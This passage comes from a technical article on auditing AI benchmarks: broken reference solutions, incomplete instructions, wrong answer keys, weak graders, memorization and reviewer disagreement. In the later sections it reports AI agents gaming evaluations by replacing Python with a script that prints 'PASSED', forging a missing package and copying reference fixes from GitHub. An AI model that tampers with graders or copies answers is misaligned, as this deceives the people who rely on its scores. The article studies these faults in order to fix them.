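|---|---|---|---|
| Broken reference | The reference solution fails | 14 | Repair the solution, grader or task |
| Infrastructure-limited | Infrastructure caused at least half of the ordinary failures | 8 | Fix the environment before drawing conclusions |
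| Passable only by bypassing the grader | A saved file or change defeats the intended check | 4 | Redesign or exclude |
| Certified-unsolved candidate | At least one reference run is on record, and all of them passed | 78 | Keep as a hard task |
| Uncertified | None of the above | 21 | Leave unresolved until there is more evidence |

Because the categories are applied in order, a task with both a broken reference solution and a faulty environment counts only as a broken reference, so infrastructure problems may be more common than the eight cases suggest. The auditors recorded a bypass only if they found something that was still in place when the grader ran, and they had to find it without relying on the score. They did not count an agent opening the grader's files, or making a suspicious change and then reversing it, as a bypass.

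The 78 candidates are 62 percent of the group. Another 26 tasks, or 21 percent, have an identified problem. The remaining 21 mostly reflect missing records. The paper's counts imply that none of them has a recorded pass by its reference solution, but none has a recorded failure either. Some may be sound and very hard, and running their reference solutions would be an easy first check.

The counts also show that a passing oracle run is not enough to validate a task. Of the 125 tasks, 85 had a reference solution that passed at least once. Six of these were excluded because infrastructure had caused most of the agents' failures, and one because its grader could be bypassed. A reference solution may finish in seconds and need nothing from outside the container, while an agent needs a working connection to its model for an hour or more. The reference solution can therefore pass in an environment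 where no agent has a fair chance.

The evidence behind a zero pass rate can differ greatly between tasks. On *iron-codex*, agents failed all 33 runs. The reference solution passes, infrastructure problems don't explain most of the failures, and the median failed run produced 275,373 tokens of output, so the agents were able to work on the task at length. The task remains a certified-unsolved candidate. On *pipeline-tied-weights*, all 18 runs ended in an infrastructure failure before the agent had done any substantial work. Eighteen straight failures would normally put an upper limit of about 15 percent on the true pass rate, but we can infer almost nothing about the model's ability from these runs.

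### What the certified label leaves open

Of the 78 candidates, only 25 have two or more recorded reference runs, and the other 53 have one. Contributors ran the controls while building a benchmark, as each submission needed them, and the number of reference runs varies a lot between tasks. One successful run is usually enough for a submission to move forward. Most additional runs were probably for tasks that their authors revised or reviewers questioned, though the audit doesn't report the reasons.

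One or two passes are weak evidence that a grader is stable, so even the stricter group of 25 is only modestly protected against unstable graders. Lue Chee Lip and colleagues suggest repeating the reference runs and asking someone else to write an independent solution. The independent solution would be more informative, because rerunning the same code can't reveal that the tests accept only the author's approach.

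A task with this label may also be hard in a way its author didn't intend. For example, an agent may spend most of its time installing software and never reach the central problem. The auditors checked for this separately, using the step-by-step records of the failed runs, and left a task unresolved when the records didn't show what stopped the agent.

The label also doesn't rule out missing information or over-strict tests. The author's solution can satisfy a requirement that the instruction leaves out, as with the error for "abc". None of the checks for the label directly compares the instruction with the tests. Terminal-Bench's reviewers had compared them for many submissions and rejected some because the two didn't match, but the 26 known problems should still be read as a minimum.

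Some of the labels depend on judgement. On 53 disputed runs, a panel of model judges was unanimous 48 times, but its majority verdict matched the human label only 41 times. The team also tried to overturn 12 selected labels and failed each time. Moving the threshold for infrastructure failures slightly up or down changed the labels of only one to three tasks. The overall split is therefore fairly stable, even if some labels are wrong.

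### When the reference solution passes but the instruction may be incomplete

*APIFlow-Bench* has a group of tasks that may illustrate this gap, even though its items were checked more thoroughly than most. Its longer tasks are chains of up to 20 subtasks in one simulated web service. Each subtask had to pass two checks before it could join a chain, and each chain then had to pass another.

The builders first test the grader with a nop run and an oracle run. They also corrupt the evidence for each check in turn, and the grader must reject the work every time, which shows that every check has some effect. To test whether the subtask is solvable, they then have a model attempt it ten times in the software that will later run the benchmark, and require at least three passes. They chose a weaker model for this because the original one passed too often to leave much headroom. If the subtask gets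 fewer than three passes, another model uses the failed attempts to repair it.

After chaining the subtasks, the builders replay the reference solutions in order, and the grader must accept the result. If a later step depends on an earlier one, they also replay the last step alone, and the grader must reject that result.

The builders also forbid hidden requirements. A model must be able to learn everything it needs from the service's documentation or from truthful error messages. Otherwise, a model might pass by guessing, while one that correctly reports that it is stuck would fail.

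None of these gates tests whether a model can complete the whole chain from its final instruction. The ten attempts are on separate subtasks, and each assembled chain has a new, compressed instruction that describes a single goal. When the builders ran 19 models on the finished benchmark, every model failed the same 18 of the 226 chain tasks in every run. In all 18, the grader checks intermediate steps that the compressed instruction doesn't state.

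*APIFlow-Bench* does not establish whether the omission caused the failures. The reference solution passes on all 18 tasks, so each has at least one acceptable solution. Seventeen of them also belong to two task families whose graders check intermediate steps most strictly, and a sound chain graded that way might have a very low pass rate too. The builders could test the explanation by adding the missing steps to the instructions and running the models again. They left the tasks unchanged to keep the published set reproducible, and they report results with and without the 18 tasks. Excluding them raises the average pass rate on chains from 77.0 to 83.7 percent.

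A successful replay doesn't show that a solver could work out the solution from what the item provides. To test that, someone who hasn't seen the solution or the tests has to attempt the task.

Agents in *APIFlow-Bench* can ask for clarification or report that they are blocked, but they did so in only eight of the 1,710 runs on these 18 tasks, and six of those runs used one small model. In nearly all the other runs, the agent submitted an answer that failed. A benchmark builder therefore can't assume that an instruction is complete just because no agent reported a problem.

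For SWE-Serve, Williams and colleagues search for such gaps more actively. They use agents to help examine earlier patches and run records for every task they admit. They look for valid solutions that the tests reject, shortcuts that the tests accept, stated requirements that no test covers, and failures caused by the environment. People then decide what to change.

### When models agree on an answer that the key rejects

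In a multiple-choice test, a benchmark builder can compare the models' wrong answers directly. If many models choose the same one, they may share a misconception, or the answer key may be wrong.

According to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026), Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder gave twelve models 5,406 questions from MMLU, a widely used test of academic knowledge. Four models each came from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. On 69 questions, all twelve models chose the same answer and the key gave another. The researchers settled 63 of these disputes, and the key was wrong in all 63. The models' answer was right in 61. Of the other two questions, one had no fully correct option, and experts chose a different option for the other.

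One question asked what happens to US net exports and gross domestic product (GDP) when someone buys a Chinese-made entertainment system. According to the answer key, both fall. All twelve models answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same. That is standard economics, because the purchase raises consumption by the same amount that it lowers net exports.

In the formula, f is tiny here. Even if the key is right on all six unresolved questions, the models agreed on a wrong answer to only about 0.1 percent of the sound questions, which is why unanimous disagreement was such a reliable sign of a bad key in this set. However, the twelve models unanimously rejected only 34 of the 85 keys in the sample that an earlier expert review, MMLU-Redux, had corrected. This signal alone would have missed the other 51, or 60 percent. On those questions, the models were divided or at least one of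 them chose the same wrong answer as the key.

The signal is weaker if the builder accepts a large majority instead of requiring every model to agree. In the medical study, all twelve models missed 107 questions, and on 94 of these at least eight models chose the same wrong answer. The auditor's objection stood for 59 of the 94, or 63 percent, and in 45 of those 59 the reviewer's own answer matched the models'. The subject, or the use of a model as auditor, may explain part of the gap between 63 percent and the MMLU result. But Kim and colleagues found that models often make the same mistakes, which is a good reason to be careful with partial agreement.

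### What item response theory can add

Comparing failures across weak and strong models can also help distinguish hard questions from those with wrong answer keys. Stronger models should do better on a sound but hard question, but they may do worse when the key is wrong because they are more likely to give the correct answer, which is then marked incorrect.

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, turned this idea into a test. Item response theory comes from educational testing, and estimates the ability of the test-takers and the properties of the questions together. In the version they used, the probability that a model's answer matches the key is

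P = γ + (κ − γ) × σ(α(θ − δ)).

Here θ is the model's ability, δ is the item's difficulty, and α is how sharply the item separates weaker from stronger models. The function σ rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The floor γ allows for guessing, and the ceiling κ is the probability that an extremely strong model would match the key. A hard but sound item should have a high δ and a κ close to 1. If κ is low, even an excellent model isn't expected to match the key.

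Direct estimates of κ were unreliable for ranking suspicious items. About two-thirds of them were almost exactly 0 or 1, which left little to rank those items by, and the fitting procedure sometimes settled on a poor solution. Land and Bikel instead fitted each item twice, with κ fixed first at 1 and then at 0, and compared how well the two curves fit the results. If the κ = 0 curve, which falls as ability rises, fits better, the item goes on a list for review.

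They applied this method to seven benchmarks, with 114 models and 20,986 items. Most of the items ask which of several answers to a prompt is best. The method flagged 874 items, and a strong model that weighed the arguments on both sides judged 81 percent of them to be mislabelled or a matter of taste, compared with 3 percent of unflagged items. Among the 200 most suspicious items, leaving aside matters of taste, 95 percent were mislabelled. A much simpler ranking, by how often the ten strongest models disagreed with the answer key, reached 91.5 percent, so much of the benefit comes from looking at where strong models disagree with the key.

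The method needs many models. With all 114 models, 98 percent of the top 100 items were mislabelled. This fell to 90 percent with 29 models and 71 percent with seven, slightly below the simpler ranking. A builder who filters with two or three models can't estimate these curves well, but can still compare the strongest model's answers with the answer key.

Item response theory also can't help with an item that every model fails, because weak and strong models score the same on it. Land and Bikel removed such items before fitting and read them by hand. They judged that, of the 27 items every general-purpose model got wrong, 22 were mislabelled and 5 were matters of taste, so none was a hard item with a sound key. One prompt asked for an implementation of a sorting algorithm, and the answer marked as better was a single sentence with no code. The pool wasn't especially difficult for these models,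 so f was close to zero and nearly every item they all failed was flawed, as the formula predicts. A set of frontier coding tasks, where f is much larger, should contain more genuinely hard items.

A listed item can still have a correct key. The list included six of the 165 questions from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Land and Bikel had assumed that its keys were correct because each question was included only if two independent experts answered it correctly. On these six questions, weaker models seem to have guessed roughly at random, while stronger ones chose the same plausible wrong option. The resulting curve looks like that of an item with a wrong key, so only someone who knows the subject can tell the two apart.

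Sometimes the quickest way to settle a dispute over an answer key is to trace the key to its source. One question in JudgeBench, a test of models as judges, asks how far a hawk's dropped prey travels before it hits the ground. The original problem set gives the correct answer, 209.1 metres. The key changed to 198.7 metres when the question became a multiple-choice item in MMLU-Pro, and JudgeBench copied the error. Another item asks how many apples two people eat in 30 days if each eats four a day. The key is 150 and the correct answer, 240, isn't among the options, so even a capable model can pass only by choosing a wrong answer.

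### Filtering before expert review

Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult academic questions released in 2025, sent a question to expert reviewers only if leading models of the time had failed to answer it. This filter kept easy questions out, but it also raised the share of questions with wrong answer keys among those the reviewers received.

Later checks suggest that many errors got through. In 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse examined the text-only chemistry and biology questions and estimated that published research contradicted about 29 percent of the answers. The exam's organisers then commissioned a review of biology, chemistry and health questions, and found that experts disagreed with about 18 percent of the answers. The two figures measure slightly different things, and neither applies to the whole exam, which also covers mathematics and many other subjects.

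The difficulty that made these questions attractive to include also made them hard to review. Few people could verify the answers quickly, and a mismatch between a model's answer and the key couldn't help identify mistakes, because the filter kept only questions where every model's answer differed from the key. Reviewers could have learned more by comparing the models' answers with each other. A question on which several strong models independently gave the same rejected answer deserved a closer look than one on which their answers were scattered.

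## Why a model passes an item every time

Eight passes in eight runs often mean that an item is easy, and builders usually read them that way. But a model could also pass the duration item every time because it saw the author's solution in training, or because the solution is still in the container's git history. Or all four tests of the new behaviour might use the string "1h30m", so a function that returns 5400 for anything containing an "h" would pass. Builders can't tell from the pass rate whether an item is easy or has one of these faults and needs repair.

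### Submissions that ought to fail

The nop run, which tests an agent that does nothing, takes the least effort of any check on a grader and can expose serious faults. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) ran an agent that returned only empty responses on the airline tasks of τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark. It passed 38 percent of them, while an agent built on GPT-4o passed 35 percent. Some of the tasks ask for things that the airline's rules forbid, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. A competent agent should look up the rule and refuse, but the grader gave the same credit for doing nothing. In *MultiVerse* (2026), a newer benchmark of tool use, a do-nothing agent passes none of the 397 tasks.

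To find faults that an empty submission misses, the builder has to submit work that is deliberately wrong in a specific way. While repairing a benchmark of large programming tasks, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026, *SWE-Bench Pro V2*) found a task whose tests covered only the error cases of a new cache. A cache whose read function always returned false and whose write function did nothing would have passed. For the duration item, a builder could write three or four wrong parsers in a few minutes, including one that ignores the minutes, and check that each fails.

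*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) automated this for SWE-bench Verified. A language model introduces small faults into the reference solution and looks for versions that still pass the tests. Three models vote on whether each version is wrong, and another model call writes a test to reject it. These tests, along with others for code that the old tests never reached, strengthened the grading of 50.2 percent of the 500 tasks. They rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had passed before, or about 20 percent, and the top agent's score fell from 78.8 to 62.2 percent. *Probe to Generate* (2026) uses a similar method. In one of its examples, the tests check the output of a function that escapes special characters but never run the URL-processing code that depends on it, so a patch that leaves that code broken passes.

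The 20 percent figure may be too high. An earlier project, UTBoost, strengthened only 10 of the same 500 tasks, which lowered the top agent's score by one point. Yu and colleagues highlight a case in which 25 patches fail a new test because they don't convert a database password to text when it is something else, such as a number. A reviewer could object that the issue asks only for a different way of passing the password. Wu, Feng and colleagues warn in *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) that additional tests can reject valid alternatives as well as expose missed faults. A stronger grader therefore needs checking against several correct solutions, not just the author's.

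Selecting hard items doesn't avoid weak tests. Yu and colleagues strengthened the tests for a similar share of tasks in a sample from the original SWE-Bench Pro, where the best agent at the time scored only 45.9 percent.

### Reading the runs that passed

Some shortcuts are visible only in the log of what the agent did. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) examined both successful and failed runs on CORE-Bench Hard, a set of 45 tasks in which an agent reruns the code behind a research paper and reports a result. A language model screened the logs of successful runs for cases where the agent hadn't reproduced the paper, hadn't done the right final calculation, or could have read the answer from an existing file, and people then read the flagged logs.

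Nadgir and colleagues found shortcuts in 20 tasks. One task asked for the label of the blue line in a plot, which an agent could guess from the plotting software's default colour order. In another, the agent could get the answer by counting rows in an existing file. When an agent took an unexpected route by running only the part of the code it needed, but still calculated the answer correctly, they left the task unchanged.

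Repeated runs offer little protection against guessing because a model may make the same guess every time. On a question with four options, a model that does this has a one in four chance of passing all eight runs. If its guesses were random and independent, the chance would be about one in 65,000.

A log can show that a model took a shortcut, but not whether it needed to. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) describes agents that completed tasks properly even though the setup left a shortcut open. To find out whether a model needs the shortcut, the builder has to close it and run the model again. While repairing SWE-Bench Pro, Dan and colleagues found that a frontier model had copied reference solutions word for word from GitHub on 351 tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, the model still solved 237 of them, about two-thirds. Chance may explain some of the 114 losses, but probably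 not most. Dan and colleagues also describe a separate repair of the same benchmark, in which blocking leaks turned 186 of one model's passes into failures and only 15 failures into passes. Chance alone would produce about as many changes in each direction.

Agents can also tamper with the machine that grades them. In the original SWE-Bench Pro setup, a script that replaced the Python program with one that printed "PASSED" got full marks without editing any source code. The repaired version copies the agent's patch into a fresh container and grades it there. This exposed several runs in which agents had forged a software package they couldn't download.

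### Answers remembered from training

A model that remembers an answer may leave no sign of this in the log. One way to check is to question the model before it sees the code. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave models the identifier of a SWE-bench Verified task and a few pieces of its description, then added more over several rounds. Human experts checked the replies for details that weren't in the prompt. For every model they evaluated, more than 65 percent of tasks showed some evidence of leakage, and on more than 18 percent of tasks the model recalled parts of the actual fix or the tests.

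The lower figure is more worrying. A model might name the right file from general familiarity with a popular project, as an experienced programmer could, but that familiarity is less likely to let it reproduce a particular fix. Even when a model does reproduce the fix, the probe shows only that it has memorized it, and the model may have solved the task without using that memory.

Builders can also compare passing solutions with the reference. *E2E-SWE* (2026), a benchmark in which models write whole codebases, measures the share of 12-token sequences in a model's code that also appear in the original. For Claude Fable 5, the share was above half on 30 of 186 tasks, and above three-quarters on 13. *SWE Atlas* (2026) made a similar comparison and found no cluster of near-identical passing solutions, but notes that this doesn't rule out memorization. Overlap is better evidence of memorization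 in long programs, because two programmers could easily write almost the same ten-line duration parser independently.

The third method is to rewrite the item so that remembered details no longer help. Chen and colleagues renamed files and functions, reordered definitions, rewrote code near the bug and paraphrased the issue, without changing what the software does. Scores fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points. The largest drop came from a model that they tested only on the 300 tasks with the strongest evidence of leakage, so it isn't comparable with the others. Renaming caused most of the drop. Paraphrasing the issue alone lowered scores by at most 2 points, so builders who only reword the question will miss most of the effect.

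Renaming lowered GPT-5.4-mini's score on SWE-bench Verified from 46.8 to 35.6 percent, so the model kept about three-quarters of its original score without the familiar names. The drop could be due to memory, but renaming could also make code harder to follow. On 110 tasks created after the model's release, it scored 17.3 percent with and without the changes. That supports the memory explanation only weakly, because the model solved about 19 of these tasks, and a drop in the same proportion as on SWE-bench Verified would have been just four or five tasks.

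### A pass doesn't prove that an item is feasible

A model can pass an item from memory even when no one could reasonably solve it from the instruction. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible.

The benchmark item `django-14725` comes from Django, a widely used web framework. Its tests require a new parameter called `edit_only`, but the problem statement doesn't explicitly ask for one. A programmer could add the same feature under another name and fail. In its recorded reasoning, GPT-5.2 mentioned an `edit_only` parameter that was "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2". Django did introduce it in version 4.1, and OpenAI concludes that the model was drawing on the release notes.

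The item is infeasible because it doesn't provide a name that the solver needs. Like a successful oracle run, a pass from memory relies on knowledge that a fresh solver lacks. OpenAI describes only this one of the 31 passes in detail, so memory may not explain them all. A model can sometimes guess a name from a project's naming conventions, and reviewers can wrongly call a task impossible.

Dan and colleagues argue that every task in their repaired benchmark is solvable because at least one frontier system solved it. They acknowledge that their setup can't prevent memorisation, and the fixes were public before the models were trained, so this argument is weaker than it looks. They have better evidence for the tasks whose instructions they revised. For each one, a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution had to pass the hidden tests by working from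 the new text.

### Broken tasks that passed on SWE-Bench Pro

Comparing the best score on a benchmark with its share of broken tasks shows that models pass many flawed items. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, from July 2026, gives a best score of 80.3 percent on the public part of SWE-Bench Pro. It also reports two reviews of the same benchmark, in which AI agents under human supervision found 200 broken tasks (27.4 percent) and software engineers found 249 (34.1 percent).

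Both percentages match a total of 731 tasks, the same set used to compute the score. The best model therefore failed about 144 of them. Even if all of those were broken, it must have passed the remaining broken tasks.

| | Agent review | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks judged broken | 200 | 249 |
| Tasks the best model failed | 144 | 144 |
| Broken tasks that passed, at least | 56 (7.7%) | 105 (14.4%) |
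| Tasks marked mainly as having low-coverage tests | 30 | 69 |
| Passed despite a different main fault, at least | 26 (3.6%) | 36 (4.9%) |

These numbers are minimums. The real numbers are higher if the model failed any sound tasks, which it almost certainly did. The minimums assume that the reviewers' labels are right, and they count tasks the model passed when it was scored, which it might not pass every time.

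Models can pass tasks with low-coverage tests because those tests accept incomplete work. The last row is harder to explain, because the other faults are over-strict tests, missing requirements and misleading instructions, which should make good solutions fail. Models may have passed these tasks by remembering or copying the original fix, which had the required details. This is plausible because Dan and colleagues found copying on this benchmark. Some passes may also be lucky guesses about an unstated convention, or the reviewers may have judged some tasks too harshly.

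### Why false passes survive

People read failed runs when a score looks too low, but they have less reason to read successful ones. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42 percent on CORE-Bench. According to Anthropic, a researcher then found faults such as a grader that rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…", and the score rose to 95 percent after repairs and a change of agent software. Nadgir and colleagues later found the 20 shortcuts in the benchmark's hard version by reading successful runs too. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified covered only the 138 tasks that its model o3 didn't solve consistently, which left the other 362 unexamined.

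Checking only a model's failures, or only its passes, can make its score less accurate. Suppose a model passes 400 of 500 items, but 40 of those passes are false because the tests are weak. Of its 100 failures, 30 are also false because the tests reject correct work. The model has really solved 390 items, or 78 percent, so its score of 80 percent is close. If the builder reads every failure and repairs the tests behind the 30 false ones, the score rises to 86 percent, which is 8 points too high. Each repair is correct, but the 40 false passes still count toward the score.

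Dropping all-pass items without reading them removes the false passes among them, but it also discards hard items with one missing test that a few more lines of test code would have fixed. The filter still misses weak tests that accept a model's wrong solutions only some of the time, because those items pass some runs and fail others.

Insufficient tests may be harder to repair than unstated requirements, even after builders find them. Dan and colleagues fixed 119 of 141 tasks with unstated requirements, usually by adding a short sentence. They repaired one of 34 tasks with insufficient tests and discarded the other 33 because their engineers didn't write new tests.

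Builders don't need to read every pass to correct the imbalance. If one pass in twenty is false, a reader who can recognise a false pass has a 95 percent chance of finding at least one among 59 chosen at random. If any turn up, more passes are worth reading, starting with those that were unusually short or came from a model that usually fails similar items. Zhu and colleagues suggest looking closely at agents that succeed only on the difficult tasks, because they may be using a shortcut.

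### What to do with items that are simply easy

After a builder rules out leaks and weak tests, some sound, easy all-pass items will remain. The argument for dropping them is strongest when the benchmark is meant to compare the best models. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) calls a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are statistically alike and close to the maximum score, and items that all of those models pass bring a benchmark closer to saturation. At the Terminal-Bench 3 average of about $3.70 an attempt, running 100 such items five times each would also cost $1,850 per model. The real figure is probably lower, because successful runs tend to be shorter. In tests of three open-weight models, Dan and colleagues found that the typical failed run produced 1.6 to 2.0 times as many output tokens as the typical successful run.

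Making an easy item harder is tempting because its environment and tests already exist. *Good Benchmarks* (Bercovich, 2026), a guide based on work on Terminal-Bench, recommends doing this with a new conceptual problem in the same field rather than just a tighter numerical threshold. It also describes authors who start with an instruction that works and delete words until the model fails, which makes the item less clear without making the work any harder. Deleting the sentence about "45s" from the duration item would have this effect. Asking for a parser that handles durations across a change to summer time would add a real problem, but it would also make a new item, with new tests to check and new runs to pay for.

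Easy items can also be worth keeping, because an item that is easy for the filter model may not be easy for the cheaper models that many people use. On the repaired SWE-Bench Pro, Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4 percent of the tasks and Haiku 5.5 solves 87.2 percent. Dan and colleagues publish the full set of 642 tasks and a hard subset of 51, on which Opus 5 scores 98.0 percent and Haiku 5.5 scores 52.9 percent. Users can choose the set that suits the models they are comparing.

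Easy items are also useful for measuring reliability and cost. A model with a true pass rate of 95 percent will pass eight runs in a row about two-thirds of the time, so an all-pass item may still fail one time in twenty. That failure rate matters to someone who runs the same kind of task every day. Setups with the same score can also differ in cost. Nadgir and colleagues found two setups that both scored 97.4 percent on their corrected version of CORE-Bench, but one cost about 60 percent less.

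Finally, easy items can serve as regression tests, which check that a new version of a system still does what the old one did. Anthropic recommends moving tasks with high pass rates into a regression suite that runs continuously. Nadgir and colleagues found an example of why such tests are needed. With the same model, GPT-5.1, accuracy differed by about 40 percent between two versions of the agent software, and the newer version was worse. Such a drop would be harder to see in a set of only items that the model often fails.

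A regression set doesn't have to include every easy item. If a builder has 200 easy items and an update breaks ten, a random sample of 40 has about a 90 percent chance of including at least one broken item. For most builders, it makes sense to keep such a sample, report it separately from the main score, and use the saved resources for harder items. Builders should first check that each sampled item's grader rejects a few deliberately wrong solutions, because a weak grader would keep passing a system that had got worse.

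## What human reviewers check and how reliable they are

Reviewers read the instruction, tests and reference solution for each item flagged by repeated runs, and decide whether a capable person could work out what was wanted and get credit for doing it. Many benchmark builders treat this judgement as the final check, so reviewers' mistakes end up in the published benchmark.

### The reviewer's questions

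A reviewer of the duration item has six questions to answer, and each needs its own evidence.

| Question | Good evidence | How reviewers can be misled |
|---|---|---|
| Is the item feasible? | Someone who hasn't seen the solution or tests solves it and passes | The reference solution passes because its author knew an unstated detail |
| Does the instruction cover everything the grader requires? | A line-by-line comparison of the instruction and the tests | After reading the solution, the reviewer stops noticing gaps |
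| Does the grader accept every correct solution? | Several different correct solutions all pass | The builder tried only the author's solution |
| Does the grader reject wrong solutions? | Deliberately wrong solutions all fail | The builder tried only an empty submission |
| How difficult is the item? | The time people took to solve it, or an expert's estimate | Models fail it for some other reason |
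| Is it realistic? | A practitioner recognises it as work that someone would pay for | Specialist vocabulary impresses a reviewer from another field |

For the second question, Bercovich suggests imagining two experts who each write a grader from the instruction alone. Any solution that passes one grader should also pass the other. For the duration item, one expert might test that "abc" raises an error and the other that it returns an empty value. Their disagreement would show, before any model ran, that the instruction doesn't specify how to handle invalid input.

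A difficulty rating makes sense only for a sound item. In OpenAI's *SWE-bench Annotation Instructions*, reviewers estimate how long an experienced engineer would need to solve an issue after a few hours with the codebase. If the issue is too ambiguous to solve, they must assume that someone has clarified it, so the rating describes a version of the item that models never see. A benchmark builder who forgets this may mistake repeated failures on a "15-minute" item for a weakness in the model when the item is impossible as published.

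A benchmark built from real tasks can still be unrealistic if its grading is too lenient. METR (2026) asked four maintainers of three open-source projects to review 296 AI-written patches for SWE-bench Verified issues as if they were ordinary contributions. About half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions. Some had poor code quality, while others broke other code or didn't fix the problem. The agents had no chance to respond to feedback, as a human contributor would, so the result doesn't show that they were incapable of writing acceptable patches.

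### The first large campaign

The items in the original SWE-bench came from resolved issues in 12 Python projects, and the tests came from the code changes that resolved them. The developers had written those tests to check one particular fix. In one scikit-learn item, the issue is that the library ignores an option called `copy`, but the test requires a deprecation warning with exact wording that the developers had settled in a discussion the solver can't see.

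*Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how OpenAI removed unfit items from SWE-bench with the help of 93 developers who knew Python. Each developer had to pass an onboarding test based on 50 items that OpenAI's engineers had carefully labelled. Three developers then independently reviewed each of 1,699 randomly chosen items. They rated the clarity of the issue and the fairness of the tests from 0 to 3, with 2 or 3 meaning the item was unfit.

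OpenAI kept the most severe of each item's three ratings, so one objection was enough to remove an item. At least one reviewer objected to the issue description in 38.3 percent of items and to the tests in 61.1 percent. OpenAI removed 68.3 percent of the items because of these objections or other major problems.

Suppose three reviewers each wrongly object to 20 percent of sound items and miss 30 percent of flawed ones, and their mistakes are independent. If any one objection removes an item, the builder loses 49 percent of the sound items and keeps only 3 percent of the flawed ones. If removal takes two objections, the builder loses 10 percent of the sound items but keeps 22 percent of the flawed ones. OpenAI acknowledged that its one-objection rule was probably overzealous. A builder with plenty of candidates can reasonably accept losing about half the sound items, but more than 3 percent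 of the flawed ones will remain if reviewers tend to miss the same flaws.

The questionnaire was also better at finding some faults than others. Its main question about the tests was whether they would reject correct solutions. Reviewers could report tests that accept wrong solutions only under a general question about other major issues. This may help explain why Yu and colleagues could later strengthen the tests for half of the finished benchmark.

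The reviewers' time estimates appear in *SWE-bench Multimodal* (2024), which uses them for comparison with its own items.

| Estimated time to solve | Share of the 1,699 reviewed items | Share of the 500 published items |
|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 24.5% | 38.8% |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 53.3% | 52.2% |
| 1 to 4 hours | 19.4% | 8.4% |
| Over 4 hours | 2.8% | 0.6% |

About 540 items survived the review. OpenAI included as many of the longer ones as it could and filled the remaining places at random. Even so, only 45 of the about 377 items estimated to take over an hour (12 percent) made it into the final set. About 37 percent of the shorter items survived the review. Larger changes probably come with more tests for details missing from the issue. Reviewers who found an issue confusing may also have given it a longer estimate.

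With the best open-source agent software, GPT-4o's score rose from 16 percent on the original benchmark to 33.2 percent on the new one. The new benchmark's larger share of short items could explain some of the rise. But scores also rose within the difficulty bands, most clearly in the two shortest, as OpenAI expected if it had removed impossible items. The bands are wide, though, so the items left in each may also have been easier.

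### How often reviewers agree

Oliva, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2025), in *SPICE*, used OpenAI's released labels to measure how often its reviewers agreed. Their measure, Krippendorff's alpha, is

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance).

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement between reviewers, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Alpha was 0.41 for the fairness of the tests. For the clarity of the issue, the paper gives 0.24 in one place and 0.21 in another. All are well below 0.67, the usual minimum for relying on such labels. If each reviewer objected to 40 percent of items at random, two reviewers would disagree on 48 percent. With the same objection rate and an alpha of 0.41, they would disagree on about 28 percent.

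Oliva and colleagues then applied the same procedure to 840 items from another collection. Seven software engineering researchers spent 882 hours on it over seven weeks, with two of them labelling each item. They trained for a week on OpenAI's examples and met regularly to discuss conflicts, but their weekly alpha never reached 0.67. It ranged from 0.24 to 0.46 for clarity, and from just below zero to 0.39 for tests. Agreement on tests was highest in the first week, when many items came from a project the team had already discussed in depth, and lowest when they reached a project none of them knew well.

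Reviewers who know a project still sometimes disagree about its patches. METR also showed its maintainers 47 human-written patches that their projects had already merged, without saying where the patches came from. The maintainers accepted only 68 percent, although on average they rated the patches about 90 percent of the way to being ready. They lacked their usual automated checks and were looking at old code, which probably led them to reject some patches they would otherwise have accepted. Still, the high average rating suggests that much of the disagreement was about final details.

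Later researchers who wanted reliable labels had to discard many of OpenAI's. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026) kept only items on which all the reviewers agreed, then corrected typical labelling errors. This left 1,076 items with usable labels for clarity and 833 for tests, or 63 and 49 percent if the starting pool included all 1,699 items. The cleaned set contains mostly clear cases, so a tool trained or tested on it may be less accurate on disputed items.

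The share of items that a review removes depends on the pool of items and the builder's rule for keeping them, so it isn't a direct measure of quality. For *Multi-SWE-bench* (2025), 68 annotators and an internal team of 14 engineers checked 2,456 items in several programming languages and kept 1,632, or 66 percent. For *MobileDev-Bench* (2026), 541 items passed automated checks that run the code, and human reviewers then kept 407 of them, or 75 percent.

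One reviewer's vote without an explanation is therefore weak evidence. An objection is more useful if the reviewer identifies the faulty line of the test and describes a correct solution that the line would reject, because someone else can then check the objection. One reviewer with such an example should outweigh two who saw no problem. Authors often defend a missing detail as standard in their field, and Bercovich similarly says they should have to cite an authoritative source for that claim.

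### Auditing the items that reviewers had approved

By early 2026, the best models were solving about 80 percent of SWE-bench Verified, and OpenAI investigated whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the benchmark. It selected the 138 items that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each item, and another team verified any problem they reported. OpenAI found material flaws in 82 of the 138 items (59.4 percent).

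In 49 of these, the tests required specific implementation details, so they rejected many correct solutions. In 26, the tests checked behaviour that the description didn't mention. The other seven had miscellaneous problems.

All 82 items had passed the 2024 review without a serious objection from any of three developers. One item, from the code checker Pylint, asks for type information to appear in diagrams. The tests import a function, `get_annotation`, that the description doesn't name, so a working solution without that function fails immediately. The 2024 instructions had warned reviewers about this problem, including new function names that only the original solution introduced, but all three reviewers missed it or thought it minor. If reviewers tend to overlook the same details, a third reviewer helps much less than the earlier arithmetic suggests.

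Another item comes from a change to the mathematics library SymPy that fixed three separate issues. The item describes one of them, but the tests cover all three. Models often fixed the described issue but failed the tests for the other two.

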